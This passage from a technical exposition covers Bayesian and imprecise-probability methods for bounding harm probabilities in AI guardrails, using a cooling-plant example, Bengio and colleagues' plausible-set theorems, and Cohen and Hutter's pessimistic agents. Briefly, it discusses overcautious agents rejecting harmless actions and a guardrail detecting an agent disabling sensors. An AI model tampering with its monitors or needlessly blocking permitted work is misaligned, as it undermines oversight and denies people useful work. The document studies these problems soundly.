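The plant has only four models, but an unknown probability usually has a continuous range of possible values. Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2016), in *Data-efficient Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains*, compute the confidence that such a system meets its specification. Suppose the probability *p* that slow pumping heats the plant could be anything from 0 to 1, and the engineers have the trial results from earlier, in which an identical plant became hot 8 times in 1,000. The method has three steps:

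1. Find the *feasible set*, which contains every parameter value that satisfies the specification. A model checker expresses the harm probability as a formula in the parameters. Here the formula is *p*/2, so a limit of 0.01 makes the feasible set *p* ≤ 0.02.
2. Update a prior over the parameters by counting transitions. The usual choice is a *Dirichlet distribution*, whose settings act like counts from imaginary earlier trials. With two possible next states it becomes a Beta distribution. A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and 8 hot and 992 normal outcomes turn it into Beta(9, 993).
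3. Integrate the posterior over the feasible set. The result is about 0.998, the posterior probability that the plant is within the limit.

The average harm is 0.0045, half the posterior mean of *p*. On the same data, Hoeffding's interval led to a rejection and the Clopper–Pearson interval only just allowed the action.

With several parameters, the integral is hard to calculate exactly, so the method draws samples from the posterior and calculates the fraction that falls in the feasible set. If several transitions depend on the same parameter, it pools their counts. This avoids the problem in the example of the drone and the two gaps, where the rectangular set treated one unknown wind as two.

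Polgreen and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated chain with an unknown parameter θ. The specification required the chain to reach one state before another with probability above one half, which was true exactly when θ was above 0.5. They compared the method with statistical model checking, which estimates the share of runs that satisfy a property by checking a sample of runs. Both methods started from uniform priors. The error was the squared difference between the reported confidence that the specification held and the truth, counted as 1 if it held and 0 if it did not. With more than about 2,000 recorded transitions, the new method's error was smaller than the numerical error of its integration. Statistical model checking did not reach that precision even with 200,000 transitions.

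The difference arises because statistical model checking discards every run that ends before the property is settled, whereas the Bayesian method uses each parameterised transition in those runs. But the Bayesian method was also given the chain's structure in advance, and its advantage depends on that structure being correct. Neither method did well when θ was close to 0.5. About half of the posterior then falls in the feasible set, however narrow the posterior becomes, so the confidence stays near one half.

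*Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to systems with actions. Before each round of data collection, the program predicts how far each available policy would move the confidence towards 0 or 1, and follows the policy that would move it furthest. In the paper's test, the specification held for parameter values between 0.369 and 0.75. The chosen policies gave more accurate confidence values than random ones, except near the edge of this range. At a true value of 0.4, the error grew with longer runs, because the extra data made the posterior narrower, and a small error in the position of a narrow peak can move most of it across the edge. High confidence from little data is therefore less reliable when the estimated parameter is close to the edge.

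### Between the mean and the maximum

In the average, many models that predict low harm can offset a few that predict high harm, while the maximum depends only on the worst model. Several measures lie between the two. The *percentile criterion* is the smallest level that the true harm probability stays within with posterior probability at least 1 − ε. Delage and Mannor proposed it for MDPs in 2010, in terms of reward. For the plant, the 95 per cent level is 0.02, because models 1 and 2 have a combined weight of only 0.90 and model 3 is needed to reach 0.95. An action passes this test if and only if the engineers are at least 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit.

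*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that the percentile criterion becomes the worst-case criterion when the percentile is raised to 100. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that finding the best policy under the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, but that Delage and Mannor have an approximation that improves as data accumulates for every action.

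The percentile says nothing about how bad the remaining models are. The plant's 95 per cent level would still be 0.02 if model 4 made damage certain. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) deals with this by averaging the harm probability over the worst part of the posterior. The worst 5 per cent of the plant's posterior weight consists of all of model 4, with weight 0.01, and 0.04 of model 3's weight of 0.09. The average over this part is

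(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.02) / 0.05 = 0.116.

Splitting model 3 matters when the list of models is finite. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the measure as an average over all models at or beyond the percentile. For the plant, that definition would include all of model 3 and give 0.068.

| Worst share of posterior weight | Percentile harm level | Average harm in the worst share |
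|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.116 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.5 |

At a share of 100 per cent, CVaR is the ordinary average, 0.0086. It stays within the limit only if the share is at least 84 per cent, so being even slightly cautious in this way means rejecting the action.

The verifier must apply CVaR to the models, not to the outcomes. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to chance and model uncertainty together, which makes sense when outcomes differ in degree. But if harm either happens or doesn't, the worst 5 per cent of all outcomes includes every harmful one, so CVaR is just the average probability of harm divided by 0.05, or 0.0086/0.05 = 0.172. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) treats chance and model uncertainty separately, with an inner measure for the risk under each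 model and an outer one, such as the mean or CVaR, over the posterior.

The result also depends on how often the measure is applied. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it at every step, each time drawing a new model from the same posterior. This allows a step-by-step calculation, but it also lets the model change between steps, as rectangular sets do. If the measure is the mean, the 100 occasions of slow pumping again give 0.58 instead of 0.24.

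### Sensitivity to the prior

The main objection to all these measures is that they depend on the prior. Raising model 4's prior weight from 0.25 to above 0.30, with the rest divided equally, would push the average harm above 0.01 and change the verdict. The colleague who started with 0.9 on model 4 gets an average of 0.11 from the same logs.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose the engineers had listed model 4 twice, once for a blocked valve and once for a failed sensor, with the same predictions for both. With five equal priors, the average would be 0.0135 and the verifier would reject the action, even though nothing about the plant had changed.

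With a continuous parameter, the prior matters most when harm is rare. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the standard formula. If the prior estimate is *p*₀, with the strength of *n*₀ trials, and an outcome occurs in a share *p̂* of *n* real trials, the posterior mean is

(*n*₀ · *p*₀ + *n* · *p̂*) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

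Suppose slow pumping has not heated the plant in any trial. Under a uniform prior, with *p*₀ = 0.5 and *n*₀ = 2, it takes 48 such trials to bring the average harm down to 0.01. Under another weak prior, with *p*₀ = 0.1 and *n*₀ = 1, it takes only 4.

Bayesians usually reply that data eventually overwhelm the prior. If the plant had a second, independent set of logs with the same likelihood ratios between the models, the colleague's average would fall from 0.11 to 0.005, and both sides would accept the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior converges on the true model under suitable conditions, including that the prior gives that model some weight. The reply is weaker for severe and rare harms, because the most informative trials may be too dangerous to run.

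Another reply is to base the prior on what people have observed. Experts seldom know a model's individual transition probabilities, but they may know how the whole system has performed. In an example from Gerasimou and Zhao, a fruit-picking robot has succeeded in 80 per cent of 200 earlier missions, with an average time of 4.75 seconds. Their tool searches for priors on the transition probabilities that reproduce these figures, then uses them to predict something nobody recorded, such as energy consumption. If several priors fit about equally well, the engineers can choose the one with the highest predicted consumption. In a controlled test, the predicted means were within 0.004 of the reference values. But Gerasimou and Zhao had calculated those values from the same performance figures, so the test shows that the tool converts beliefs into priors accurately, but not that the beliefs are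 true.

Bayesians can also rightly point out that the worst-case rule requires its own judgement about which models to include. But adding a doubtful model to an uncertainty set can make the worst-case verdict stricter but never more lenient, whereas adding one to a Bayesian's list takes weight away from the other models, so a harmless-looking model can make a dangerous action pass.

A cautious assessor might therefore choose a pessimistic prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more systematic version called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives. It has to repeat this search for every question because no prior is the most pessimistic for every measure of reliability, as *Assessing Safety-Critical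 Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows for self-driving cars. The most pessimistic prior for one measure can even be optimistic for another.

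## The most cautious of the plausible models

Bengio and colleagues propose a compromise between averaging the models' harm probabilities and letting any single model rule out an action. A model can rule out an action only while the evidence leaves that model plausible, so the verifier uses the highest harm probability among the models with enough posterior weight.

They prove one version of this rule for independent data and another for the data of a system that learns as it acts.

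### Independent data

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The verifier has a countable list of models, no two of which give the same distribution, and the true model *m** has positive prior weight. A classical theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior weight of *m** tends to 1, so from some point on, *m** has more weight than any other model on the list.

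Write *h*(*m*) for the harm probability of the proposed action under model *m*. The verifier multiplies each model's posterior weight by *h*(*m*) and picks the model *m̃* with the largest product. Proposition 3.3 of the paper states that, after enough data, *h*(*m̃*) is at least as high as the true harm probability *h*(*m**). The proof is short. Because *m̃* has the largest product,

P(*m̃* | *D*) · *h*(*m̃*) ≥ P(*m** | *D*) · *h*(*m**).

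If *m** is the most probable model given *D*, P(*m̃* | *D*) can't exceed P(*m** | *D*), so *h*(*m̃*) must be at least *h*(*m**). For the cooling plant, model 4 has the largest product, 0.005, so the rule gives a harm probability of 0.5.

The rule can fail before *m** has the largest weight. Suppose model 3 is true, but the logs so far give models 1 to 4 weights of 0.009, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.001. Model 2 would then have the largest product, and the verifier would report a harm probability of 0.004 when the true one is 0.02.

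The theorem guarantees that this stage ends but not when. Its length depends on how much the models' predictions of the data differ. If model 3 is true, each hour of slow pumping raises the logarithm of the ratio of its weight to model 2's by about 0.033 on average. Starting from the plant's weights of 0.09 for model 3 and 0.30 for model 2, the two would be equal after about 37 hours. If two models differ only in what happens during a rare storm, this stage might take decades. The engineers can't use such a figure to decide when the bound has become valid, because calculating it requires knowing which model is true.

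The data that an AI system collects are seldom independent in any case, since its actions depend on what it has already learned.

### How far the true model's weight can fall

The second version drops the assumption of independence. Each model gives a probability for the next observation given everything before it. The posterior may never settle on *m**, for instance because the system stops visiting the situations that would distinguish *m** from other models. The proof therefore relies on the weaker fact that the weight of *m** is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior value.

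Let *W* be 1 divided by the posterior weight of *m**. By Bayes' rule, an observation *z* changes *W* to

*W* · Σ P(*m* | *D*) · P(*z* | *m*, *D*) / P(*z* | *m**, *D*), with the sum over all models *m*.

The expected new value when *m** is true is the sum of this expression times P(*z* | *m**, *D*) over every *z* that *m** allows. The denominator cancels, leaving *W* times the total probability that the weighted average of the models gives to those observations. That total is at most 1, so *W* never rises in expectation, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

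We can check this with the cooling plant. With equal priors, model 3 has a weight of 0.25, so *W* is 4. Suppose model 3 is true and the controller slows the pumps for an hour. The plant becomes hot with probability 0.04. Because this is much stronger evidence for model 4 than for model 3, model 3's weight drops to about 0.038 and *W* rises to 26.25. The plant stays normal with probability 0.96, in which case model 3's weight rises to about 0.325 and *W* falls to about 3.07. The expected value of *W* is 0.04 × 26.25 + 0.96 × 3.07, which is 4 again.

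*Ville's inequality*, which also limits the running score in a confidence sequence, states that a non-negative supermartingale starting at *W*₀ has a probability of at most *W*₀/*L* of ever reaching a level *L*. Here *W*₀ is 1/P(*m**). Choosing *L* = 1/(δ · P(*m**)) makes the probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(*m** | *D*) ≥ δ · P(*m**) at all times.

In general, nobody can improve on this. Suppose there are only two models, and the true one has a prior weight of 0.01. The true model gives a particular first observation a probability of 0.05, the other gives it a probability of 1, and both assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards. The observation occurs with probability 0.05. If it does, the true model's weight falls to about 0.0005, which is 0.05 times its prior, and stays there.

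### The plausible set

Sort the models by posterior weight, heaviest first, and call them *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on. For a chosen number α between 0 and 1, the *plausible set* contains every model *m*ₙ for which

P(*m*ₙ | *D*) ≥ α · [ P(*m*₁ | *D*) + … + P(*m*ₙ | *D*) ].

A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones. At α = 1, only the heaviest model qualifies. As α approaches 0, every model with any weight qualifies, and the rule becomes the worst case over all of them.

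Now suppose α is less than δ · P(*m**). The combined weight in the brackets never exceeds 1, so any model with a weight of at least α belongs to the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of *m** never falls below δ · P(*m**) and therefore never below α, so *m** is always in the set. Whenever it is,

*h*(*m**) ≤ max *h*(*m*), over all *m* in the plausible set.

This is Proposition 4.5, the paper's main result. It has no waiting period, and with probability 1 − δ it holds for all times and all actions at once, so like the worst-case bound it still holds after a search through many actions. The set is finite even if the list of models is infinite, because each new member increases the set's combined weight by at least a fixed factor. If the heaviest model has a weight of 0.6 and α is 0.0125, the set has at most 41 members.

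α is hard to choose because it depends on the prior weight of the true model, which nobody can identify. This doesn't matter if all the priors are equal. Otherwise, the engineers have to decide how low that weight might be and set α accordingly. A long list of models also requires a very small α. With a million equally weighted models and δ = 0.05, α must be less than 0.00000005.

### The plausible set for the cooling plant

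Each of the plant's models has a prior weight of 0.25, so α must be less than δ/4. The table gives the largest α at which each model still belongs to the set.

| Model | Posterior weight | Combined weight with heavier models | Largest α | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

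At δ = 0.05, α can be just under 0.0125, so model 4 drops out and the bound on the harm probability is 0.02. At δ = 0.03, α has to be under 0.0075, so model 4 returns and the bound is 0.5. The bound changes at δ = 0.04. Requiring 97 per cent confidence instead of 95 makes the bound 25 times as high, although few engineers could give a reason for preferring one figure to the other.

The verifier rejects the action at either setting because the permitted level is 0.01, whereas it accepted the action when it used the posterior average of 0.0086. If model 3 is true, the rejection is right, because the actual risk is twice the limit. If model 1 or 2 is true, the plant gives up a safe and useful action. To get the action accepted, the engineers would have to exclude model 3 as well, which requires a δ above 0.36. The guarantee would then hold with a probability of less than 64 per cent.

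The 95 per cent credible set from the previous section also consists of models 1 to 3 and gives the same bound of 0.02. But the 95 per cent is a posterior probability at one moment, and the credible set could regularly leave out a true model that started with a low prior. The guarantee for the plausible set holds at all times and whichever model is true, provided that model's prior weight is large enough for the chosen α.

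Like the average, the bound can change when somebody redescribes the same possibilities. Suppose the engineers again list model 4 twice, as a blocked valve and as a failed sensor. Each of the five models now has a prior weight of 0.2, so with δ = 0.05, α must be under 0.01. One copy of model 4 has just enough weight to qualify, and the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.5. The theorem still holds, because this version allows identical models, but the bound has lost most of its usefulness.

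Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound, Proposition 4.3, which needs no plausible set. The verifier takes the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability and divides it by δ · P(*m**). With probability at least 1 − δ, the result never falls below the true harm probability, because the posterior weight of *m** is then always at least as large as the divisor. For the plant at δ = 0.05, this gives 0.005/0.0125 = 0.4, twenty times the bound from the plausible set. At δ = 0.01 it gives 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The weaker bound's one advantage is that a verifier can approximate the posterior much more easily than it can find the plausible set.

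### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a *bandit*, a standard problem where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with 10 binary features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. An arm's mean reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and the actual reward varies around this mean with a standard deviation of 1.

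Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a model. The agent gives the models equal weight at first, updates the weights after every reward, and tends to pick arms with a high expected reward. If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this threshold at about the mean reward of a typical best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm with a mean at the threshold causes an explosion half the time, and pulling one with a mean two points lower does so about 2 per cent of the time. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

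Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated harm probability is above a rejection threshold *C*. If no arm is left, the episode ends. The experiment compared four guardrails, with results averaged over 10,000 episodes:

- The first used the harm probability under the model with the largest product, as in Proposition 3.3, although the data were not independent.
- The second used the highest harm probability in the plausible set, as in Proposition 4.5, for various values of α.
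- The third used the posterior average.
- The fourth "cheated" by using the harm probability under the true model.

With a small *C*, the cheating guardrail kept deaths close to zero. At *C* = 0.1 it allowed many, because *C* limits only the risk of each action, and that risk accumulates over a long series. If the agent takes 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each, the chance of at least one explosion is about 0.93, even if the guardrail estimates every probability correctly. The posterior average prevented all deaths when *C* was small. With a larger *C* it led to frequent deaths and generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

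The results for the plausible set depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail seldom rejected anything and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at *C* = 0.1 explosions became so common that they reduced it. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so deaths and reward were both low, even at the larger values of *C*. With α in the middle range, the guardrail did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α.

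These results are less favourable to the plausible set than they may seem. Each model has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. If α is above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore does not cover the settings that let the agent earn a good reward, and at those settings the rule had no consistent advantage over the average. The test was also easy, since the agent could calculate the posterior exactly and the true model was always on the list.

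In a second test, the agent picked arms at random, without rejections or explosions, and the researchers recorded how often the highest harm probability in the plausible set exceeded the true one. For the larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But among actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the harm. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, for which an overestimate is of little use. An evaluation based on how often a guardrail's bound holds should therefore count the dangerous actions separately.

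### Pessimistic agents and their mentors

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduced the idea of taking the worst case over the models with the most posterior weight. Its agent chooses its own actions, whereas the later work is about checking another system's actions. The agent adds models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. For the cooling plant, a β of 0.95 would include models 1 to 3, and a β of 0.99 would include all four. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) introduced the ratio test with α in work on imitation learning.

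An agent like this avoids anything new, so it might never learn to do much. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a *mentor*, either a human or a policy known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. The agent keeps a posterior over possible mentors as well as over world models. At each step it draws one of each at random and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose if this amount exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero.

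Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to favour heads.

Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has not happened yet and that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The designers do not have to know what *E* is or why it would be bad. The proof uses a twin of the true model, which makes exactly the same predictions until *E* happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. While *E* has not happened, no observation can favour one of the two over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value *c*. The true model's weight is unlikely to fall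 far, for the reason given above, and so the twin's weight is unlikely to fall far either. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that brings about *E* has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then either prefers another action or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* · P(*m**)).

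With a prior weight of 0.25 on the true model, a ratio *c* of 0.01 and β = 0.9999, this is 0.04. The theorem doesn't cover the mentor, who could still cause *E*. It applies to an idealised agent that nobody could run in a complex environment, and the results about performance hold only in the limit of infinite time.

Bengio and colleagues use a similar pair of models to show how a guardrail could deal with tampering. Under one model, *H* = 1 means that harm has occurred, and under the other it means that the sensors have recorded harm. The two make the same predictions while the sensors work, so data from working sensors cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the plausible set is likely to contain both. If disabling a sensor counts as harm under the first model, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to do so. Averaging the two models would lower the estimated probability of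 harm in proportion to the second model's weight.

### Overcaution

The models that make the pessimistic agent safe also make it overly cautious. For every harmless event that has never happened, some model matches the truth until the event occurs and then predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems. However large the dataset, some simple theories that fit it may classify harmless actions as harmful, and nobody has yet bounded how much this would hamper an AI system.

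The prior can exclude some twins. Once the data have ruled out most other models and the true model has nearly all the weight, a twin stays in the plausible set only if its prior weight was at least about α times the true model's. In a case like the plant's, with α just under 0.0125, a twin that predicts disaster would drop out if its prior weight was a hundredth of the true model's. But if the true model starts with a prior weight of one in a million, α has to be so small that even twins predicting very contrived disasters remain.

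Bengio and colleagues consider a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour a plausible solution. At the plant, the guardrail blocks slow pumping partly because of model 4, and while it does so, it can't collect the observations that would refute that model. A human operator could slow the pumps instead. If the plant stays normal for one hour, model 4 is ruled out. After 56 such hours in a row, model 3's weight is low enough that it is excluded too at δ = 0.05. The bound then falls to 0.004, and the guardrail accepts the action.

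However, the operator then takes on the risk that the guardrail avoided. If model 3 is true and the operator stops as soon as the plant overheats, the chance of damage before the 56 hours are up is about 45 per cent. A mentor helps most if they have information the verifier lacks, or if they can practise on an expendable plant. It is also unclear how much of Cohen and Hutter's theory applies to a guardrail, because they proved their results for an agent that decides when to ask for help, while a guardrail only accepts or rejects what another system proposes.

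### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio and several of his co-authors have continued this work at the research organisation LawZero under the name *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using it as a guardrail for other AI systems, including powerful agents. The guardrail would also reject questions with a sufficiently improbable premise, because the probability of harm given an event of probability zero is undefined, and an estimate near that point could be badly wrong.

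*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory of the component that makes the estimates. This component, called the *Predictor*, is a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so "the valve is open" and "the operator wrote that the valve is open" are different statements. Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

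The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an output with the probability of harm if the output is withheld. It measures the difference in *log-odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, an increase from 0.001 to 0.002 counts about as much as one from 0.1 to 0.18. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the output. This assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true.

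The new design is less cautious than the 2024 rule in one important respect. It applies its threshold to the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over models, rather than to the maximum over a plausible set. A dangerous model with a small weight can therefore again be outweighed by the others. The 2026 paper relies on a conservative threshold and on withholding answers when uncertainty is large. It states that its guarantee is relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior itself captures the relevant hazards.

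Their theorem addresses another problem from the 2024 list, the errors of a learned estimator. It bounds the probability that training produces a *dangerous* Predictor, one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, calculated from the exact posterior, by more than a set amount. Suppose we sort randomly initialised Predictors into groups with similar training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of any group. Then the probability is at most *C* · *R*.

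The proof takes a few lines, and the case for safety depends mostly on the argument that *R* and *C* are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot can do severe damage only if the guardrail wrongly passes 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). But a single flaw could cause all the mistakes, and the theorem does not assume independence, so this figure does not estimate *R*. Nobody can currently calculate *R* or *C*. Repeated training runs and deliberate searches for dangerous Predictors could show that a claimed value is too low, but could not confirm it.

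The theorem also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. This assumption could fail if many outputs each add too little risk to trigger the threshold but together add a great deal. The theorem also excludes harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data, which the plausible set was meant to handle. If model 3 is true at the cooling plant, a perfect Predictor would still assign a harm probability of 0.0086 to an action whose true risk is 0.02.

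## Sets of probability distributions: credal sets

Conservative Bayesian inference takes the most pessimistic result across many priors. A verifier can generalise this idea by replacing the single posterior with a *credal set* of admissible distributions over the world models. Each distribution gives an average harm probability, and the verifier reports the range of these averages.

### Known odds and unknown odds

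Peter Walley set out the theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. He argued that a precise probability needs supporting evidence, and that people with little evidence often have beliefs too indefinite to represent with a single number.

Suppose that damage at a cooling plant requires a valve to stick and an operator to override the controller in the same hour. Records from thousands of identical valves put the probability of sticking at 0.02, but there is no data on the operator. A Bayesian might assign the override a probability of 0.5, treat the two events as independent and report a harm probability of 0.01. At a second plant, long records show that operators override the controller exactly half the time, and the Bayesian again reports 0.01. The two reports match, even though the first depends on a guess about the operator and the true probability could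 be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. A credal set that admits every override probability consistent with the records gives that full range for the first plant and the single value 0.01 for the second.

Dalrymple objects to the argument, which a Bayesian might make, that 0.5 is the least informative choice. He says such arguments depend on a reference measure, a prior view of which possibilities count as equal, and that nothing supplies one for a pair like "accident" and "no accident". He still needs a number for a strategic model in the same document, and gets 0.5 from a different argument, based on the difference in value between the two outcomes.

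### Upper and lower probability

For a credal set *K*, the *upper probability* of harm from an action is

max Σ P(*m*) · *h*(*m*), over all distributions P in *K*, with the sum over all models *m*.

The *lower probability* is the corresponding minimum. A cautious verifier accepts the action only if the upper probability is within the limit. If the lower probability is above the limit, the action is too risky under every admissible belief. If the limit falls between the two probabilities, whether the action is too risky depends on which belief one adopts, and the operators might look for more evidence before giving up the action.

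Walley interprets the lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth £1 if damage occurs, and the upper probability is the least they would sell one for. At prices in between, they decline to trade. This answers the Dutch book argument for using a single probability. Someone who follows these prices accepts only bets whose expected value is at least zero under every distribution in the set, so no bookmaker can combine the bets into a sure loss.

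The Bayesian average and the worst case are the two extremes of this rule. If *K* contains only the posterior from the four-model example, the upper and lower probabilities are both 0.0086. If *K* contains every distribution over the four models, the upper probability is 0.5, which comes from the distribution that puts all the weight on model 4. No distribution can give more, because an average can't exceed its largest term.

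Many authors require a credal set to be convex, meaning that it also contains every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures (taking the *convex hull*) leaves the upper probability unchanged. Suppose *K* contains the engineers' posterior, which gives an average harm of 0.0086, and the posterior of their colleague who started with 0.9 on model 4, which gives 0.11. An equal mixture gives 0.059, and any other mixture gives a value between the original two. The verifier therefore only has to check the set's corners, the distributions that are not mixtures of other members.

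### Doubting the posterior or the prior

A common way to build a credal set is to start with one distribution P and admit that it may be wrong by some amount ε. The *contaminated* set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) · P + ε · Q,

where Q can be any distribution at all. With ε = 0.05, the engineers keep 95 per cent of P and let the remaining 5 per cent go wherever it does the most damage.

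They can do this after updating on the plant's logs or before. If they contaminate the posterior, the worst choice of Q puts everything on model 4, and the upper harm probability is

0.95 × 0.0086 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.033.

The limit is 0.01, so the verifier rejects the action.

If the engineers contaminate the prior, the worst choice of Q again puts all its probability on model 4, which raises that model's prior weight from 0.25 to 0.2875 and lowers the others to 0.2375. The engineers then update on the logs, which were 60, 30 and 9 times as probable under models 1, 2 and 3 as under model 4. Model 4's posterior weight is 0.012 and the upper harm probability is 0.0096, so the verifier accepts the action.

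| Contaminated distribution | Lower harm probability | Upper harm probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0086 | 0.0086 | Accept |
| Prior, 5% | 0.0077 | 0.0096 | Accept |
| Posterior, 5% | 0.0082 | 0.033 | Reject |

The results differ because the logs are evidence against model 4. If the engineers add the extra 5 per cent to the prior, updating on the logs reduces it to about 0.2 per cent. If they add it to the posterior, the logs don't affect it.

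Contaminating the prior expresses doubt about the starting weights alone and assumes that the models predicted the logs correctly. Contaminating the posterior also covers doubts about the logs, such as a faulty thermometer, but the upper probability can then never fall below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, however many logs the plant collects. With a second, independent set of logs like the first, the upper probability would be 0.0021 for the contaminated prior but still above the limit for the contaminated posterior.

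The verdict also depends on the choice of ε. Rejecting the action requires an ε of about 0.3 per cent if it applies to the posterior, and about 6.7 per cent if it applies to the prior. A credal set therefore still requires a judgement about numbers, though a range at least shows how much depends on that judgement.

### Updating and dilation

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and collect the results. A very large set can then prevent any learning. If the engineers admit every prior over the four models, the set includes a prior that puts all its weight on model 4. Evidence that is possible under model 4 cannot shift that weight, so the upper harm probability stays at 0.5.

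New evidence can also widen the range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. In strict dilation, the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Suppose slow pumping causes damage if a relief valve is stuck, and only then. Good records put the probability of a stuck valve at 0.008. A warning lamp is meant to light when the valve is stuck, but a technician may have wired it backwards, so that it lights when the valve works. Nobody has good odds on the wiring. The engineers admit every probability *q* from 0.1 to 0.9 that it is correct, and treat the wiring as independent of the valve. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a stuck valve when the lamp is lit is

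0.008*q* / (0.008*q* + 0.992(1 − *q*)).

| What the engineers know | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have not looked at the lamp | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| The lamp is lit | 0.0009 | 0.008 | 0.068 |
| The lamp is dark | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.0009 |

Before anyone looks at the lamp, the probability of harm is exactly 0.008, and the verifier accepts the action. After someone looks, the probability ranges from 0.0009 to 0.068 whether the lamp is lit or dark, and the verifier rejects the action. The engineers know this in advance, so if they want to slow the pumps, they have a reason not to look.

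Critics regard this as a serious fault, because free information shouldn't make a decision worse. Defenders reply that the range accurately reflects what the engineers know, since the risk after a reading depends on the wiring, and they know hardly anything about that. Both points seem right to me in this example, but a verifier still needs a policy for responding to the lamp's readings. If it accepted the action regardless of the reading, damage would follow in 0.8 per cent of cases whatever the value of *q*.

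### Time consistency

The lamp example violates *time consistency*. A decision rule is time-consistent if it ranks one plan above another now whenever it would do so after every possible observation. Here the verifier would refuse the action after either reading, but accepts it before the reading.

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) found a condition under which worst-case reasoning over a set of distributions is time-consistent. The set must be rectangular, in a sense close to the one used for robust MDPs. Combining one member's distribution for the next observation with other members' distributions for what follows each possible observation must give a distribution that is also in the set. The verifier can then calculate the worst case backwards, one step at a time, and get the same answer as if it had considered whole plans from the start.

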